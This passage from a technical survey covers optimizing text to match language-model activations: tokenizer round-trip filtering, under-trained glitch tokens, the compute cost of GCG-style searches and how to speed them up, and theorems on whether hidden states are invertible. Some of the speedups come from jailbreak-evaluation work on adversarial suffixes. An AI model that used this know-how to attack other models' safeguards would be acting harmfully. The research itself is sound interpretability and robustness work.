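Whether to filter out candidates that change when converted to text and back depends on the target and on how the result will be used. If the target is a hidden state from a prompt someone typed, filtering every candidate removes only wrong answers, because the original prompt passes the filter. In tests like those of Skapars and colleagues, where the hidden prompt is a random token sequence, the same filter could reject the right answer. Someone who studies a neuron on their own copy of a model may not need a filter, provided they publish the token IDs along with the text.

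### Special tokens, incomplete characters and invisible ones

Tokenizers never produce some of the tokens in their vocabulary from typed text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call these tokens unreachable and detect them by decoding each token alone and re-encoding the result. The tokenizers of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma have a token for every possible byte as well as ordinary tokens for letters. Typing a letter always gives the ordinary token, so its byte token goes unused. In the Command R models, more than 1,400 emoji tokens were unreachable. An experimenter can run this check once and remove such tokens before the search starts, but whole texts still need their own check, because tokens such as "!" and "=" pass individually but may merge when adjacent.

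Special tokens are markers that developers add by hand, for example to show where a text begins or ends. They can change a model's state drastically, so a search may find them useful. Whether typed characters can produce them depends on the software. Some programs convert the marker's written name into the special token, some treat the name as ordinary characters, and some remove it. Decoding can also silently drop the marker. In Yan and Murawaki's test, start and end markers were the main reason that failures in Llama 2 persisted. Some special tokens are entirely untrained because developers reserve them for later use. Jamba, a model with a vocabulary of 65,536, has 1,542 of these. The simplest solution is to leave special tokens out of the search, unless they are the subject of the study.

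Some tokens hold incomplete characters because UTF-8, the common text encoding, stores many characters as several bytes. An English letter takes one byte, most Chinese characters take three, and an emoji usually takes four. A BPE token may hold only some of a character's bytes, and *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) describes tokens that hold the end of one character and the start of another. Decoding such a token alone usually gives a replacement symbol (�), and encoding that symbol gives different tokens. Banning all such tokens would be too strict, since neighboring tokens can supply the missing bytes. The eleven byte values from F5 to FF in hexadecimal never occur in valid UTF-8, so a search can safely exclude tokens containing them.

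Invisible characters can pass the filter and still be lost later. A zero-width space takes up no room on the screen but has its own character code, so it may survive decoding and re-encoding, then disappear when someone copies the text from a document. Control characters behave similarly. Printing the token IDs beside an optimized text reveals both kinds.

Meister also points out that a tokenizer can alter the text, for example by converting accented letters to a standard form, replacing unknown characters or removing spaces. A check that starts from tokens may miss this if the altered text gives the same tokens. Comparing the typed text with its decoded version reveals the change.

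### Under-trained tokens

The token " SolidGoldMagikarp", with its leading space, passes every round-trip check because typing it produces exactly one GPT-2 token. But it almost never appeared in the training data of some models that use GPT-2's tokenizer.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, came across anomalous tokens while developing a gradient method for finding prompts. They sorted the token embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest to the center of each, expecting a typical member. Instead, the same few strange tokens kept appearing, including " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", and they rarely belonged to that cluster. Many were close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

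These tokens also had odd effects on the models. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT answered "distribute". Rumbelow and Watkins tested the whole vocabulary and found 374 problematic tokens, of which they considered about 133 "truly weird". Most of the rest were parts of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the tokenizer was trained on raw web pages, including usernames, game logs and shop software, while the models were trained on more carefully selected text. A string that was common in the tokenizer's data but almost absent from the models' data would get its own token, but the models would hardly be trained on it.

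Land and Bartolo used this explanation to find such tokens from a model's weights. Many models use one embedding matrix to read tokens and another to predict them. In these models, if a token never appears in the training text, its input embedding gets no useful updates, and weight decay, which gradually shrinks weights during training, pulls it towards zero. An unusually short input embedding therefore suggests that the token was missing from the training text.

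GPT-2 uses one matrix for both purposes, so this doesn't work. Every training step pushes down the predictions for tokens that aren't the right answer, and for a token that is never right, these pushes all go in much the same direction. Land and Bartolo average the output embeddings of tokens known to be unused, which gives a reference vector u, and compute for each token i

1 − (e_i · u) / (‖e_i‖ ‖u‖).

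A small value means that e_i points in nearly the same direction as u, which suggests that token i is under-trained too.

They then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with prompts that should make the model repeat the token. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the probability the model gave it stayed below 1%.

| Model | Vocabulary size | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
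| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 993 | 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Gemma 1 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |

Which tokens are under-trained depends on the model as well as the tokenizer. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has three times as many confirmed under-trained tokens as GPT-2 XL. One of them is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which wasn't confirmed in GPT-2. Pythia has few, probably because it and its tokenizer were trained on the same dataset, the Pile.

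To see how many tokens the 2% limit missed, Land and Bartolo tested nearly the whole vocabulary of OLMo v1.7, an open model whose training data is public. They confirmed 191 tokens, compared with 175 in the suspicious 2%. The method is less reliable when developers apply weight decay differently. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, so its unused input embeddings didn't shrink.

#### Work since 2024

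Tang and colleagues cite reports of such tokens in the newer models GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6. Their three tests flagged 17.2% of the vocabulary in Llama-3.1-8B and 11.9% in Qwen3.8-27B, far more than the 0.1% to 1% that Land and Bartolo usually found. Most of the gap probably comes from how the two studies define these tokens. A model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters, so failing one of these tests doesn't show that a token is under-trained.

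Tang and colleagues also found a way to repair faulty tokens without changing the model. For each faulty token, they searched for other tokens that spell the same characters and substituted these whenever the faulty token appeared in the input. Across ten models, this fixed 85.1% of the faulty tokens on average. A round-trip filter would reject the repaired input, because the standard tokenizer never produces it. If a service used this repair, an experimenter would have to run the filter with the service's modified encoding.

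*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) warns against treating all strange tokens alike. It found clusters of objectionable vocabulary that had left a strong trace in the output weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which suggests that those tokens appeared often in the training data. How odd a token looks is therefore a poor guide to whether it is under-trained.

### Do activation searches favor under-trained tokens?

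How likely a search is to pick tokens near the average embedding depends on the kind of search. GCG ranks a replacement token v by the first-order estimate, which depends on e_v · g, where e_v is the token's embedding and g is the gradient. The average of this score over the vocabulary is μ · g, where μ is the average embedding. A token whose embedding is very close to μ therefore scores close to the average, whatever the gradient. GCG shortlists only the best 256 tokens at each position, about the top 0.5% of GPT-2's vocabulary, so such tokens should rarely be included.

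In models whose untrained embeddings shrink towards zero, e_v · g is close to zero for those tokens, which is usually an unremarkable score as well. But if ordinary embeddings share a strong common component, nearly all of them may score well above zero for some gradients. The untrained tokens would then have the lowest scores and fill the shortlist.

Searches that optimize soft tokens and then replace each with the nearest vocabulary token have the opposite bias, toward tokens near μ. Suppose a soft token and the ordinary tokens all lie at distance 1 from μ, in unrelated directions. The soft token is then about 1.41 from each ordinary token but only about 1.00 from " SolidGoldMagikarp", which is 0.06 from μ in GPT-J. An ordinary token would be nearer only if its direction from μ were within about 60 degrees of the soft token's. Rumbelow and Watkins saw this effect when the tokens nearest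 to their cluster centers came from outside the clusters, although those centers were averages of embeddings and not the result of an activation search.

*GlitchMiner* (2024) shows that a gradient-guided search can find anomalous tokens when its objective rewards them. The search maximizes the uncertainty of the model's next prediction, which was higher for the anomalous tokens studied than for normal ones. This objective is based on the model's output and was chosen because it picks out anomalous tokens. An objective based on a neuron that responds to "for example" does not reward them in a comparable way.

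The few under-trained tokens that a search tests might also have unusually large effects, in either direction, even if their rank on the shortlist is average. Llama models add no position vector to the embedding, and the first layer begins by rescaling its input to a standard length. A nearly zero embedding therefore becomes a full-sized vector in a direction that training has barely shaped. The gradient at an ordinary token can't predict this change.

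Counting these tokens in optimized texts would be a better test than geometry of whether the search selects them more often than chance, but the count needs a baseline. With 67 under-trained tokens in GPT-2 XL, a random 20-token text has a 2.6% chance of containing at least one. With 3,161 in Gemma 1 2B, the chance is 22%. Finding one in a single optimized text is therefore weak evidence of such a bias. Replacing it with an ordinary token and measuring the activation again would at least show whether it contributes to the activation.

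### When to exclude them

Excluding under-trained tokens makes sense when the aim is to learn what a neuron or latent responds to in normal text, since the model's reaction to a token it never learned is little evidence of that. It also makes sense when the text has to work on other models, where the same token may be well trained. Land and Bartolo's confirmed tokens make up only 0.13% of GPT-2 XL's vocabulary, but the tokens that fail the tests of Tang and colleagues make up about a sixth of Llama-3.1-8B's, including many from ordinary words. A fluency penalty may make a separate exclusion list unnecessary, because a model that gives a token less than 1% probability even when asked to repeat it will seldom give it a high probability elsewhere.

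Excluding anomalous tokens is riskier when the goal is to recover a recorded prompt, because the search can never recover a prompt that contains an excluded token. The strings these tokens represent occur in product names, database fields and program code. But even a search that includes them might return the wrong one, because under-trained tokens with very similar embeddings may produce nearly identical activations.

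The confirmed lists also contain fragments of real languages. Land and Bartolo found under-trained non-English tokens in GPT-2, long words from several European languages in Llama 2, and part of the Japanese name of Waseda University in Rakuten 7B, a model adapted for Japanese. Excluding these tokens from the search could make a neuron seem more specific to English than it is. Running the search both with and without them would show whether this happens and whether the highest activation depends on them.

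## What a search costs

Nearly all the cost of a GCG search comes from testing candidates. Let T be the number of steps, W the search width, and F the cost of one forward pass on one text. Each step also needs a gradient, which takes a forward pass and a backward pass, and a backward pass costs at most about as much as two forward passes. The total is therefore about

T × (W + 3) × F.

Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, the code that Akar adapted for activation targets, runs 250 steps with a search width of 512 by default, so optimizing one text takes 250 × 512 = 128,000 candidate tests. The gradients add the equivalent of 750 forward passes, which is less than 0.6% of the compute for those tests.

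The cost of a forward pass depends on the text, the model and the target layer:

F ≈ n × P × (ℓ / L),

where n is the number of tokens, P is the number of weights in the model's layers, and the target is in layer ℓ of L. Each weight takes part in about one multiplication per token. Attention adds a term that grows with the square of the text's length, but it is small for short texts. GPT-2's layers contain about 85 million weights, so a 20-token text needs 1.7 billion multiplications.

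| Search over a 20-token GPT-2 text | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| 250 steps, width 512, target after layer 12 | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 250 steps, width 512, target after layer 6 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 250 steps, width 64, target after layer 6 | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| 150 steps with soft tokens, target after layer 6 | 3.8 × 10¹¹ |

The soft-token search is almost 300 times cheaper than the discrete search with the same target, because it tests no candidates.

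Longer texts take proportionally more compute. Akar tried suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens on Gemma 2 2B, with five seeds for each length, and chose 20 tokens because longer suffixes took more time for little gain. A suffix that has to work for 20 prompts needs 20 forward passes per candidate, or 2.56 million in all. Twenty separate searches would need the same number, but this suffix can be used on new prompts without another search.

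### Running less of the model

Stopping at the target layer halves the computation when the target is halfway up the model, but saves much less for targets near the top. The highest of Akar's four target layers is layer 22 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B, so stopping there would save only about 15% and 29%.

A fluency penalty removes this saving, because the model has to run all its layers to produce token probabilities. It also has to compare each final vector with the whole vocabulary, which takes another 770 million multiplications for 20 tokens in GPT-2. For a target after layer 6, the penalty therefore nearly triples the computation per test. Taking the probabilities from a smaller model would take less computation, but the texts might be harder to understand.

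A search can also save computation by reusing results for text that doesn't change. When a fixed prompt comes before the optimized tokens, causal attention makes the prompt's internal values the same for every candidate. The program can therefore cache the prompt's keys and values, which are the vectors that later positions read through attention, instead of recomputing them for each candidate. nanoGCG does this by default.

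Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Suffix-Based Jailbreak Evaluation with Prefix-Shared KV Cache*, found that caching made GCG 1.6 to 2.0 times faster on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using prompts of about 78 tokens and a 20-token suffix. Their output loss also required the model to process a reply of about 93 tokens for every candidate. An activation loss doesn't need the reply, so the speedup could be larger. With a 78-token prompt, a 20-token suffix and five formatting tokens, the model would process 25 tokens per candidate instead of 103, about a quarter as many.

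The cache can take a lot of memory. In Llama 2 7B it needs about half a megabyte per token, so a 78-token prompt takes 41 megabytes, and one copy for each of 512 candidates would take 21 gigabytes. In one of the GCG tests by Wang and colleagues, ordinary caching raised peak memory from 30 to 100 gigabytes, and some other search methods ran out of memory with it. They avoided this by storing a single copy and expanding it for one layer at a time, which reduced peak memory to 27 gigabytes without slowing the search.

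Reuse also helps little when few texts share the prefix. *RKSC* (2026) shared prefixes across a batch of eight on Qwen2.5-7B and found no speedup at 128 or 256 tokens, a 1.13x speedup at 512, and a 1.45x speedup at 1,024. A GCG step shares the prefix among many more texts, which probably explains why reuse helps it even when prompts are much shorter.

A search that maximizes a neuron's activation usually has no fixed prompt to cache. It could still reuse the computation for the tokens before each swap, which make up almost half of the text on average. But the candidates in a batch change tokens at different positions, so the program would have to group them by position first. This would be easier with ARCA, which tests all its candidates at one position before moving to the next.

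### Testing fewer candidates

Running time is almost proportional to search width. Wang and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3 8B with two Nvidia A100 GPUs, and it took 40 minutes with a width of 16, 73 minutes with 32, and 141 minutes with 64.

Reducing the search width, the number of swaps tested per step, saves compute at each step but makes finding a good swap less likely. With 5,120 shortlisted swaps, reducing the width from 512 to 64 lowers the chance of testing at least one of the ten best from 63% to 12%. However, eight steps at width 64 take about as much compute as one step at width 512 and can change eight tokens. Which width works better depends on whether the search needs many modest improvements or a few rare ones.

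A cheaper model can also screen the candidates. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, used GPT-2 to screen candidates for Llama 2 7B, a model with more than 50 times as many parameters. Each step works as follows:

1. Run the small model on all 512 candidates.
2. Run the large model on a random sample of 32 of them.
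3. Measure how well the two models' rankings agree on the sample, as a score α from 0 to 1.
4. Keep the (1 − α) × 512 / 8 candidates that the small model ranks best.
5. Run the large model on those, and choose the best candidate it has tested.

If α is 0.75, step 4 keeps 16 candidates, and the large model tests at most 48 instead of 512. On one A100, this cut the time per step from 9.2 seconds to 2.6. In AutoPrompt searches on two ordinary language tasks, one of them sentiment classification, the speedup was 1.8-fold.

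The score α equals (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the usual rank correlation. Two unrelated rankings therefore give α = 0.5 on average, and α = 0 means that one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. Zhao and colleagues mistakenly describe α = 0 as no agreement. With unrelated rankings, the method would keep 32 effectively random candidates, so it would amount to an ordinary search with a width of about 64, plus the compute wasted on running the small model.

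Activation targets make it hard to run the search on a smaller substitute model. The text that makes a reply more probable in one language model often does so in another, but a latent belongs to a single model, so Cardoso and colleagues rule out substitutes. A compressed copy of the target model might work, since it would have approximately the same internal directions, but it would save less compute than a much smaller model.

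Published speedups also depend on the code. The original paper on this screening reports a speedup of up to 5.6 times, but that figure includes simulated annealing, which on its own was already faster than GCG. Screening alone gave a speedup of 3.5 times on the same task. Gray Swan AI reports up to 2.9 times for its own version of the screening. *TROPT* (2026), a newer toolkit, ran the same 500-step GCG searches 2.5 times faster than nanoGCG on Gemma 3 12B, with the same settings and a similar final loss.

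Batching lets the GPU work on many candidates at once, though it doesn't reduce the number of calculations. Time per candidate falls until the GPU is fully used, after which a larger batch only uses more memory. In the width test by Wang and colleagues, time per unit of width fell by only 12% as width rose from 16 to 64, so there was little time left to save. If 512 candidates don't fit in memory, nanoGCG can test them in smaller groups without changing the search width.

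### Numerical precision

Storing numbers with fewer bits also saves time and memory. The 16-bit format bf16 keeps between two and three significant digits, whereas the 32-bit format fp32 keeps about seven. Between 64 and 128, neighboring bf16 numbers are 0.5 apart. Rounding can therefore change which of two close candidates looks better, as in this example with a single activation:

| | Exact value | Distance to target | Value in bf16 | Distance in bf16 |
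|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 100.1 | – | 100.0 | – |
| Candidate A | 100.3 | 0.2 | 100.5 | 0.5 |
| Candidate B | 99.8 | 0.3 | 100.0 | 0 |

A is closer to the target, but in bf16 the search would choose B and treat it as a perfect match. In a loss that adds up thousands of activations, many of the rounding errors cancel, so rounding only reorders candidates with similar losses. Reordering is more likely late in a search, when the remaining improvements are small. Changing the batch size can also reorder candidates, because the GPU may add the numbers in a different order and round them differently.

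Akar compared bf16 and fp32 precision on Gemma 2 2B. The rate of German replies was 53.3% in bf16 and 70.0% in fp32, a difference within the variation between seeds. Since fp32 also took much longer, Akar used bf16 for the other experiments.

Testing all 512 candidates in bf16 and retesting the best ten in fp32 would take less compute, adding only ten slower forward passes per step. Measuring the final text in fp32 is also worthwhile, especially when the loss measured during the search is close to zero.

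### Reported running times

| Search | Model | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT, 25 iterations after the beam start | Gemma 2 2B | One Nvidia A40 | About 80 seconds |
| EPO, 300 steps, 12 tokens | Pythia-12B | One Nvidia RTX A6000 | About 200 seconds |
| EPO, 150 steps, 36 tokens | Gemma 2 2B | One Nvidia RTX A6000 | About 158 seconds |

The last figure comes from Graham and colleagues, who measured 1.05 seconds per step. They ran three searches per latent, which took about eight minutes in total. Their helper models would add some time to each 150-step run: about 5 seconds for ten calls to LLaDA, the diffusion model that refills masked tokens, and about 20 seconds, or 13%, for three calls to GPT-4o. They describe the extra time as negligible, which is nearly true of LLaDA but less so of GPT-4o.

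These times don't show which method is faster, because the models, text lengths and numbers of candidates all differ. Even the two EPO results, from the same type of GPU, don't follow the cost formula. If both searches made 32 copies of each of their eight texts, the Gemma step should have taken about two-thirds as long as the Pythia step, because Gemma is much smaller, though its texts were three times as long. It took about 1.6 times as long. Gemma's vocabulary is five times larger, which makes the gradient and probability tables larger, and the code may also have differed.

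The task affects search time even more. For example, SipIt averages 28 seconds for a 20-token GPT-2 prompt when given the hidden state at every position.

### One search per feature or one scan for all

The usual alternative to searching is to scan a dataset for the passages that most activate each feature. Thompson and colleagues point out that the computation needed for searching grows with the number of features, while one scan can find passages for thousands of them. Their scans covered 100 million and 500 million tokens.

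One EPO run tests 300 × 256 texts of 12 tokens each. Including gradients, this is equivalent to passing about a million tokens through the model. A scan of 100 million tokens therefore takes about as much compute as 100 EPO runs, which is a rough break-even point.

| Search for each feature | Tokens per feature | Features that cost as much as a 100-million-token scan | Features that cost as much as a 500-million-token scan |
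|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, 50 steps from each of six starts | 105,000 | 950 | 4,800 |
| EPO, one run | 1 million | 100 | 500 |
| EPO, three runs | 3 million | 33 | 165 |

The GCG row uses the settings from Cardoso and colleagues' comparison. Searching takes less compute than scanning only when there are fewer features than the table gives. The real break-even points are probably somewhat lower, because long passages of ordinary text use more of a GPU's capacity than short candidates do. Reading many features at once adds little compute to a scan. For the roughly 16,000 latents in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, it takes about 38 million extra multiplications per token, or 2% of the compute needed to run the model.

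Scanning is the only practical choice for a complete set of latents. Searching takes 80 seconds per latent, so a single A40 would need about 15 days to search for all the latents in one layer and more than a year for all 26 layers. The Neuronpedia website already provides dataset examples for these latents, so an experimenter who studies them doesn't need to run the scan.

A new direction, such as a newly built steering vector, has no published examples. A search for it takes about 1% as much compute as a new 100-million-token scan, or 3% with three starting texts. Someone who expects to study many new directions could save the hidden states from one scan and compare each direction with them later. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, 100 million hidden states would take up about 460 gigabytes in bf16.

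## Different texts with nearly identical activations

A search may find a text that reproduces the target activation almost perfectly but isn't the text the activation was recorded from. How likely this is depends on how close the activations of different texts can be and on what counts as the same activation.

| Agreement between two texts | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact collision | Every number in the two hidden states is equal | Some pairs of texts after rounding each number to 4 bits |
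| Near-collision | The distance between the states is below a stated tolerance | Two copies of a program, one with extra blank lines at the end |
| Agreement on one feature | One neuron, projection or latent has the same value | Any two texts that leave a latent at zero |

Different texts very often have the same value for a single feature. For example, a latent for magnets is zero on both a recipe and a weather report, even though the rest of the hidden state differs greatly.

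If two prompts had exactly the same final-layer activations at the last token, the model would give both the same probabilities for the next token. Their continuations could still diverge, because every later token also attends to the earlier positions, where the states may differ.

### Collisions that counting makes unavoidable

A neuron or projection stored as a 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion two-token texts, so an average of at least 38,500 of them share each value.

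A whole hidden state of 768 16-bit numbers has far more possible values, up to 2^12,288, or about 10^3,699. The number of possible texts grows by a factor of 50,257 with each token and exceeds this total at 787 tokens. Below that length, two texts of the same length could still share a hidden state, but counting alone doesn't prove that any do.

GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, so some of its longest texts must produce identical states at 16 bits. At 32 bits, the crossover, where possible texts begin to outnumber possible states, is at 1,574 tokens, more than the model accepts. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers in each state and a larger vocabulary, so its 16-bit crossover is about 3,900 tokens, far below its limit of 128,000. This counting argument proves that texts with identical states exist but doesn't show how to find them.

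### What the injectivity theorem assumes and proves

In a paper published at ICLR 2026, Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely give different last-token states (injectivity). The theorem covers models with real-analytic components, causal attention, a finite vocabulary and a finite context length. The initial weights must come from a continuous random distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

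Suppose a toy model has one weight, w, and prompt A produces the state w while prompt B produces w². The two states are equal only if w is 0 or 1, and a weight drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being either. Any two real-analytic functions of the weights likewise have zero probability of being equal, unless they are equal for all weights.

Functions with flat parts can break the rule. If the states were ReLU(w) and ReLU(2w), both would be zero for every negative w, so all those weights would give a collision.

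For a real model, the proof therefore needs weights that separate the two prompts, which Nikolaou and colleagues construct in one of two ways. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, they switch off the layers, so that the final state is the last token's embedding plus its position vector. If the prompts differ only at earlier positions, they set one attention head to attend almost entirely to the first position where the tokens differ and copy information about that token to the last position. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts within the context length, and finitely many sets of zero volume still have zero volume when combined, the result holds for all prompts at once.

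Training needs a separate argument because it could move many different weights to the same bad value. For example, if the toy model's training loss is (w − 1)² and the step size is ½, the first step moves every starting weight to exactly 1, where A and B collide. On a transformer's usual training loss, a gradient descent step can't map a region of weights with positive volume onto a set with zero volume.

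Nikolaou and colleagues checked the activation functions of 18 models, including GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3, and found that all are real-analytic. The theorem doesn't cover sparse autoencoder latents computed with a ReLU. Anyone can deliberately create a collision by giving two tokens the same embedding.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) follows up on the result by working through it layer by layer and extending it to smooth versions of other optimizers, such as Adam. The extension excludes clipped gradients and low-precision weight updates, which are both common in practice, so for most large models the theorem describes an idealized version of their training.

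### What the theorem leaves open

States that differ in exact arithmetic may still be extremely close. In the toy model, a weight of 0.9999 gives the states 0.9999 and 0.9998, which both round to 1 in bf16.

The zero-volume argument also fails when the weights have finite precision. A computer can store only finitely many values of w, and each of them, including 0 and 1, may have positive probability.

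The theorem applies only to sequences of real tokens. Twenty GPT-2 soft tokens contain 15,360 numbers, and any continuous function that maps these to 768 numbers must give some different inputs the same output. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that many building blocks of modern networks are almost always surjective, meaning that for any given output, some continuous input produces it. This may help explain why soft tokens can match targets that text can't.

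Later work has mostly accepted and built on the theorem. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension from hidden states to output distributions. If the extension holds, two prompts with almost the same effect on a model's output still almost surely give slightly different next-token probabilities.

Researchers agree less about what "invertible" means. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) proposes calling a model invertible only if someone can actually compute the input from the output. It also points out that an input optimized to approximate a model's output may look nothing like the original. So even when a proof shows that only one prompt matches exactly, a search that stops at a good approximation may return a very different prompt.

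### Measured distances between prompts

Nikolaou and colleagues also measured how close the states of different prompts come in practice. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web pages, the Pile and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs in all. The table gives the smallest distance in each model.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
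|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The last-layer figure for Llama 3.1 8B is uncertain because the same paper gives 1.274 in another comparison. Both values are far above the collision threshold of 0.000001 that Nikolaou and colleagues used.

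The closest pairs in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B were nearly identical pieces of Python code, and most differed only by newlines at the end. In one Llama pair, the second text had several extra newlines, and the final states were 1.274 apart. In a Mistral pair, the texts differed by a single newline, and the distance was 1.146. Nikolaou and colleagues found no pair of clearly different texts this close.

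They also looked for collisions among texts that differ only in the last token. They took the 10 prompts whose states were closest to another prompt's, appended every vocabulary token to each, and compared the states of all texts that shared a prompt. Again they found no collisions. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model, which fits the vocabulary size of Gemma 3 1B, but GPT-2's smaller vocabulary would give only about 12.6 billion.

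Prompts with the same answer can have clearly different states. In one test, 10,000 prompts each had a different Wikipedia passage followed by "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", and the model's next token was always "dog". The smallest distance between any two prompts' states in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.046 in the first layer and 6.227 in the last.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude from the growth in distances with depth that later layers distinguish prompts more sharply. Von Strauss's measurements suggest that most of this growth is a change of scale. Hidden states have larger norms in later layers, and once he divided the distances by the average norm, they were roughly stable across layers. He used the 1st percentile of the distances from each prompt to its nearest neighbor. This is less sensitive to outliers than the minimum, but it ignores the closest pairs, which matter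 most for collisions.

### How rounding affects the distances

The same study tested the effect of storing hidden states less precisely. It used film reviews and web texts with Llama 3 and Qwen models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, all running in bf16. There were no exact collisions at any layer, even after rounding each number to one of 256 levels (8 bits). With 16 levels (4 bits), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers.

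The rounding was coarser than necessary because the largest number in any prompt's state set the spacing between rounding levels for the whole layer. A few extreme values could therefore make the levels too far apart for all the others. Giving each entry its own scale might have caused fewer collisions.

The study also counted near-collisions at tolerances of 0.000001, 0.0001 and 0.01. Before 4-bit rounding, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an appreciable number only at 0.01 and only in the early layers. After rounding, they occurred throughout the model and became much more common in the last third. A search should therefore use a smaller absolute tolerance for an early layer than for a late one.

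Rounding the weights doesn't make different prompts' activations identical the way rounding the activations does, because the altered model's activations can still take many values. When Nikolaou and colleagues compressed the weights of three models to 4 or 8 bits, the smallest distance between different prompts' last-layer activations grew by a factor of 1.5 to 5. These distances aren't adjusted for the length of the activation vectors, so the compressed models may simply produce longer vectors.

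### The separation margin and the half-margin rule

The separation margin is the smallest distance between the hidden states that two different next tokens produce after the same prefix. It determines how much noise a recorded state can contain before someone who knows the prefix might identify the wrong token.

Suppose the state for "cat" is at 0, the state for "dog" is at 1, and no other token is closer to either. The margin is 1. If the true token is "cat" and noise moves the recorded state to 0.4, "cat" is still the nearest. At 0.6, "dog" is nearer. In general, noise smaller than half the margin cannot change which token is nearest. SipIt relies on this rule. Larger noise can cause an error, but doesn't always.

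The proof by von Strauss shows that half the margin is an exact limit for any finite set of prompts. No two states can meet if each moves by less than that, but if states can move further, the closest pair can meet at the point halfway between them.

This gives a safe level of rounding. Rounding to evenly spaced levels moves each number by at most half the spacing δ, so it moves a state with d numbers by at most √d × δ/2. Collisions are impossible if this is less than half the margin m, or

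δ < m / √d.

For Llama 3.1 8B, √d is 64, so with a smallest distance of 1.274, any spacing below about 0.02 would keep those prompts apart. With a smallest distance of 0.620, the limit would be about 0.01. Wider spacing may also be safe, because the formula assumes that every rounding error is as large as possible and pushes the two states directly towards each other.

Nikolaou and colleagues estimated the margin in GPT-2 Small by adding 1,000 different tokens to each of 100 prompts. The smallest distance between the resulting activations, averaged over the prompts, rose from 1.85 in the first layer to 4.64 in the last. Testing all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary would give the exact margin for a given prefix, which would be smaller because more tokens might be close together.

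The rule is less useful when only the final hidden state is available and the prefix is unknown. The margin compares only texts with the same prefix, but the closest wrong text may differ at several positions. The relevant distance is to the nearest other text of any kind, and there are too many texts to measure it.

### Looking for collisions on purpose

Comparing random prompts is a weak test for rare collisions. If one pair in a trillion collided, a sample of 5 billion pairs would almost certainly contain no collisions, but GPT-2's 20-token texts would include about 10^175 colliding pairs. The theorem does not rule out near-collisions or collisions caused by rounding.

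The distance between the closest two states depends heavily on how many dimensions the states occupy. If the states of all 20-token texts were spread evenly through a ball in 768 dimensions, the closest two would still be about 57% of the ball's radius apart. In 16 dimensions, they would be about two trillionths of the radius apart, too close for even 32-bit numbers to distinguish reliably. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the states of their 1,000 continuations in GPT-2 occupied only about 16 to 21 dimensions. Those texts shared a prefix, and the states of all texts probably occupy more dimensions. But the result shows that near-collisions could be common even though random samples contain none.

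Different texts can be constructed to have very close states. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. They proved that the final states become arbitrarily close as the sequence gets longer, provided that the effect of position fades with distance.

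Averaging can give different texts nearly identical activations. Suppose the hidden state is the average of the token values, and the text is one 0 followed by ninety-nine 1s. The average is 0.9900, and adding another 1 raises it to 0.9901. Both round to 0.988 in bf16. This is consistent with the injectivity theorem because the two averages differ before rounding.

The Python pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues found have a similar form, because one text is the other plus a few trailing newlines. These pairs came from an ordinary dataset, so longer texts built to have nearly identical activations could plausibly be much closer.

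Some single-token swaps also barely change the hidden state. *TIDE* (2026) swapped pairs of similar tokens in template sentences and measured the distance between the resulting states in a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The average distance stayed small until the last few layers, and for number tokens it was small even in the final layer. A search that matches such a state approximately might therefore recover the rest of the sentence but get a number wrong.

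A search for collisions could use GCG's loop with two adjustable texts, x and y, and minimize ‖h(x) − h(y)‖². The texts would have to differ in, say, at least half their tokens; otherwise the search could make them identical or return another pair with extra newlines. Neither Nikolaou and colleagues nor von Strauss ran such a search, so the smallest distances they found are only upper limits on the minimum distance between two prompts.

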